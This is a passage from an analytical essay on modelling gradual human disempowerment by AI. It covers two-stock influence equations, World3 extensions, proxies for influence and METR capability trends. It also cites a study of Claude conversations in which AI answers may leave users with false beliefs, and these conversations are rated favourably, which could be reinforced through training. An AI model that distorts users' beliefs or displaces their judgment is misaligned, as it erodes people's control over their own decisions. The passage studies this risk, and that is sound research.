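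The model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) has two variables, human capability and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. People learn from the tasks they still do and forget as they delegate. They delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate too. Learning also depends on how much capability remains, so a population that has lost nearly all its skill recovers extremely slowly. Recovery takes roughly $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps recovery possible. With invented values of 0.1 a year for $\alpha$ and 0.01 for $\varepsilon$, that is about a thousand years, but it falls to a hundred if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The near-irreversibility therefore comes from multiplying learning by existing skill, and it would be much weaker if beginners could learn from books or from a few remaining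 experts.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also links skill to delegation. In that paper, a user's starting point determines which of two long-run outcomes they reach, and using AI can improve performance at first but reduce it later.

Only one of these models tries to cover a whole society. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) couples the economy, politics and culture in a simulation. In its scenario, governments keep attending to visible emergencies while human participation slowly erodes. Using one system to correct another fails because the correcting system is short-sighted too. This explicitly answers Jedlička, but it assumes that the balancing loops fail and does not measure how often they do.

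### AI data centres in World3-03

One version of World3 now includes AI, but it covers resources and pollution and does not model human influence. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) added data centres to the pollution sector of World3-03. They assigned a share of industrial output to AI and multiplied it by coefficients for carbon emissions and electronic waste. Both coefficients fall to a fixed floor as technology improves. A constant converts the result into the model's pollution units, which are added to the pollution from industry and farming.

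Compared with the standard run, the stock of pollution was 4 percent higher in 2040, 22 percent higher in 2060 and 45 percent higher in 2100. Its peak came later but was only 4 percent higher. The later percentages are large partly because pollution in the standard run is falling by then, so the same absolute difference is a larger percentage of it.

Guliyeva and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and warn that every coefficient could shift by an order of magnitude. As they expected, extra pollution sources raised pollution, a result that was almost certain in this model. The experiment confirms that the software can accept an AI term but does not test whether the term is right.

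A model of influence needs its own stocks, because adding robots or AI workers to World3 would do little to represent disempowerment. In World3, a surplus of workers has no effect, and everyone receives the average amount of food and services. If AI replaced half the workforce, output and life expectancy in the simulation would stay the same.

### Two stocks that support each other

The smallest such model has two stocks, people's economic influence $E$ and their political influence $P$, both set to 1 at the start. Each decays by a fraction $d$ a year, and each rebuilds the other at a rate $c$:

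$$\frac{dE}{dt} = cP - dE \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = cE - dP$$

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose $d$ is 0.10; it is above zero because laws, contracts and positions of power need constant renewal. If $c$ is also 0.10, influence stays constant. Gradual disempowerment means AI lowers $c$, for example because workers whose labor nobody needs cannot win concessions from a government by striking.

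With $c$ at 0.095, both stocks shrink by 0.5 percent a year and halve in about 139 years. If $c$ is 10 percent lower, they halve in 48 years, and if it is 10 percent higher, they double in 154 years. As in World3, a 10 percent change has a large effect because the net rate is a small difference between two larger numbers.

The loop also spreads losses from one stock to the other. Suppose $c$ is 0.095 and $E$ suddenly drops to 0.5 while $P$ is still 1. Ten years later $E$ is 0.68 and $P$ is 0.75. Anyone who measured only economic influence would report a recovery, although the total has fallen from 1.5 to 1.43. The gap between the two stocks halves every 3.6 years, while their total takes more than a century to halve.

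*Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction* (Kavadar, Demirci and Isik, 2026) reports a similar split between fast and slow adjustment in a model without AI, where state power and society power limit each other. As the product of the two interaction strengths approaches 1, the return to balance becomes very slow. The paper's numerical example of this has a product of only 0.26, and the slow adjustment takes about three times as long as the fast one. By the paper's formulas, it would take 19 times as long if both strengths were 0.9. In a society near such a threshold, a slow recovery and a permanent loss could look alike for decades.

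The growing case, which is the most favourable one, needs a ceiling because people cannot have more than complete influence. The choice of ceiling greatly changes the result. With $c$ at 0.1045, a rule that stops both stocks at 1 keeps influence at 1 forever. Modellers often prefer a smooth ceiling, which multiplies the inflow to each stock by the remaining room, $1-E$ or $1-P$. With the same value of $c$, this ceiling makes both stocks fall to about 4 percent, because the inflow shrinks toward zero as influence approaches 1.

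### Units and proxies for influence

$E$ and $P$ have no units yet. World3 measures population in people, but its pollution variable is an index that had to be constructed, and influence is more like pollution in this respect.

Income is the easiest candidate to measure. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) defines a "power shift function", the share of total income that goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI) through its labour and the capital it owns. Human influence could then be 1 minus this share. But when a company replaces its staff with AI, the function would count the AI's earnings as AI income, even though the company's human shareholders receive all of them. It also gives the same value whether those earnings go to one shareholder or a thousand.

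The share of income that goes to workers has a different problem, which is that it can fall while wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies this share is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that reduced it could make workers better off. If the share falls from 60 to 50 percent while output grows by half, total wages rise by 25 percent. Whether people also keep political power may depend more on ownership. The paper mentions Norway, which puts its oil profits into a sovereign wealth fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

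Decisions are closer to the meaning of "influence". Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many humans belong to decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a decision by agreeing. Consider a committee of nine that decides by majority, where some members always vote as an AI system advises. If four do so, the other five can still settle any question by agreeing. If a fifth member joins them, the number of independent votes falls by only one, but the remaining four can no longer settle any question on their own.

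In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied something narrower, situational disempowerment, in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that do not reflect their own values, or acts against those values. By this definition, losing a skill does not always mean losing influence. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want. The capability variable in *The enrichment paradox* could therefore fall to a low level with little loss of influence if the lost skills were of this kind.

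These proxies can move in opposite directions. Suppose AI runs most companies and citizens own equal shares in them. The workers' share of income collapses, household income rises and human control over business decisions shrinks. A modeller would report that $E$ had grown if they measured it by household income, but that it had fallen if they measured it by control over business decisions. Turner's proxies for services, by comparison, diverged by only about 20 percent.

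### The curve behind a constant

In the two-stock model, $c$ is a constant. In a real application it would have to depend on how much of the work AI does, and the modeller would probably draw that relation as a table function. The following example assumes that AI currently does at most 20 percent of all work and that both table functions fit everything observed so far. Each halving time comes from holding $c$ fixed at the corresponding value.

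| Share of work done by AI | $c$, first table | Influence halves in | $c$, second table | Influence halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.098 | 347 years | 0.098 | 347 years |
| 60% | 0.094 | 116 years | 0.059 | 17 years |
| 100% | 0.090 | 69 years | 0.020 | 9 years |

The first table is a straight line. The second bends downward at 20 percent, perhaps because employers stop needing the last workers who could disrupt production by striking. Both are coherent, and no observation from the first 20 percent can distinguish them. The pollution table in World2 had the same weakness.

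According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include finding such tipping points and distinguishing AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces them. Making that distinction has to come first, because the horizontal axis of the table depends on it. For example, a doctor who uses AI to read scans may have gained or lost influence over a patient's treatment.

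### Adding a response

A corrective response to lost influence changes the two-stock model more than any of the 10 percent changes do. Add $g(1-E)$ to the first equation and $g(1-P)$ to the second, so that people push back in proportion to how much influence they have lost. With equal stocks, influence then settles at

$$\frac{g}{g+d-c}$$

With $c$ at 0.095 and $g$ at 0.01, this is two thirds instead of zero. A response that recovers 1 percent of the loss each year is enough to prevent complete disempowerment.

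This version builds in Jedlička's view, because it assumes that people with almost no influence respond most strongly. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the opposite, which the model can represent by multiplying the response by the remaining influence, as in $gE(1-E)$.

| $c$ | No response | Response at full strength | Response weakens with influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0855 | Falls to zero | Settles at 0.41 | Falls to zero |
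| 0.095 | Falls to zero | Settles at 0.67 | Settles at 0.50 |
| 0.1045, stopped at 1 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 |

The dispute is about the top row, where AI weakens $c$ considerably. Influence then disappears if the response depends on it and survives otherwise. To refute the hypothesis, critics therefore need to do more than add a balancing loop. They would also have to show that the loop still works when people need it.

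If people also need to organise before they can act, the response might depend on influence even more steeply. With a response of $gE^2(1-E)$, a matching one for $P$, and $g$ at 0.025, influence starting from 1 settles at 0.72. But if a crisis pushes both stocks below 0.28, they never recover. This threshold comes from the assumed square, and a different power would move or remove it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks for evidence on this point. It accepts that extensive delegation may reduce human influence, but says that anyone who claims the loss is permanent needs to explain why people could never reverse it. Moon and Boudreaux propose that organisations assess whether they could return to human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. In the two-stock model, keeping these would help prevent $g$ from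 falling along with $E$ and $P$.

Some modellers acknowledge a feedback but leave it out of their models. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which proposes a measure of welfare for deciding how far to automate, treats inequality and several other parameters as fixed. Yet it acknowledges that automation changes the workers' share of income, and that rising inequality causes political instability, which limits further automation. This feedback is a balancing loop, although instability could also damage the institutions through which people exercise influence.

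### Varying parameters and structure together

Both $c$ and $d$ are uncertain, so varying one at a time would miss their combined effect. Suppose a computer draws $c$ from a normal distribution centred on 0.095 and $d$ from one centred on 0.10, each with a standard deviation of 10 percent of its mean. The results depend on how the two vary together, and nobody has data on that. If the draws are independent, influence grows in about 36 percent of the runs and halves within fifty years in about 26 percent. If $c$ and $d$ always change by the same percentage, influence declines in every run.

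The choice of structure has an even larger effect. With independent draws and $g$ at 0.01, influence eventually falls to zero in 64 percent of runs with no response, 36 percent with a response that weakens with influence, and none with a response at full strength. Readers given only one of these percentages could not tell that it depends on the structure, just as they could not tell from the million runs of Heath and colleagues that World3 has no renewable resource.

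A broad search can at least reveal such disagreement. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) ran a related economic model of automation with many different parameter values and ranked the parameters by how well they predicted wages and the workers' share of income. On average, the workers' share was lower with more automation, but it collapsed completely in some runs with very abundant capital and stabilised or even rose in others. That spread is more informative than the average, though all the runs used the same model.

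Global averages could also mislead. *The Human Utility Factor* would allow a narrower range of automation in high-inequality countries, such as South Africa and Brazil, than in its baseline. If some countries keep their influence at 1 and others fall to 0, a global average of 0.5 describes none of them and leaves out how the first group might help or dominate the second.

### Fitting a trend before any turning point

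Knowing $c$ and $d$ exactly would still not be enough to identify the right response from early data. The next table shows influence over time in the three versions of the model, with $c = 0.095$ and $g = 0.01$.

| Year | No response | Response at full strength | Response weakens with influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
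| 100 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If surveys could measure influence to within two percentage points, it would take about thirty years to distinguish the first column from the other two. The second and third columns differ by less than two points even after fifty years. By then, a society might have lost the expertise it needed to respond.

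A modeller might instead fit the growth of AI, for which data are plentiful, and let it drive the loss of influence. The result then depends heavily on the year the fit starts from. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the tasks that a system completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives three doubling times for this length. The growth factors in the table follow from them.

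| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 330-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,100-fold |

Forecasts for three years ahead based on the same measurements therefore differ by a factor of about 100. The trend fitted to the shortest window may be right, if progress has accelerated, or it may reflect a few unusually good models. If AI began to lower $c$ only after the task length had grown a hundredfold, $c$ would start to fall after 1.6 years on the fastest trend and 3.6 years on the slowest.

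The rate remains uncertain despite newer estimates. In March 2026 METR published a correction that reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. That is about a third of a doubling, so it matters much less than the choice of window. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for the tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time. This is close to METR's middle figure but uses a stricter measure. METR cautioned the same month that its tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so the newest systems are the hardest to place on the curve.

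All these figures describe what AI can do in tests, but influence depends on what people let AI do. A court or hospital may wait years to adopt a system that already performs well. A model that feeds METR's trend directly into $c$ leaves out that delay and any decision to refuse the system.

Some modellers have nevertheless given a date. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* presents a simulation in which the chance to intervene closes around 2027 under its base-case assumptions. The author calibrated the simulation to current data, but expects to be wrong in specific ways and asks readers to challenge the assumptions. The date should get the same scepticism as Turner's projected collapse by about 2015. Predicting a deadline that close requires a reliable growth rate, and here the choice of data window alone can move the start of a decline by two years.

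### No bookkeeping and no long record

Influence is harder to model than World3's physical stocks because it has no equivalent of their bookkeeping rules, which hold even if the rest of the model is wrong. When a bank lets AI approve loans, the influence that loan officers lose may pass to the bank's managers, the software supplier, the AI itself or borrowers who can now compare more offers, and the gains need not add up to the loss. Every term in the two-stock model is therefore an assumption about behaviour, including the outflow $dE$, even though it looks like depreciation.

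World3 also had seventy years of history to match before its forecast began, and several of its parameters were still unidentifiable. The longest record in the study by Sharma and colleagues covers about a year, from late 2024 to late 2025, and consists of conversations on which users gave feedback. Signs that a conversation might moderately or severely disempower the user became more common over that year, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The users who give feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more.

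The most common kind of severe case in the main sample, a serious risk of false beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The measure mostly captures *potential* disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next. It covers individuals in single conversations, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity's influence over whole institutions.

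The study found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations positively at a higher rate than the baseline. If developers train new models on such ratings, the models may learn to give more answers of this kind, which would create a feedback loop. The finding is evidence for the direction of one link in that loop, but not for its strength in finished products, because developers also use other training signals.

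Institutions that are about to adopt AI could start collecting better data now. A ministry could introduce a system in some offices a year before others and record how often officials overrule it, how often their objections change the decision, and whether they can still do the work when the system is switched off for a week. The first two measures would show how much the officials still influence decisions, and the third would give a rough value for $g$ in one institution while officials who remember the old procedure still work there.
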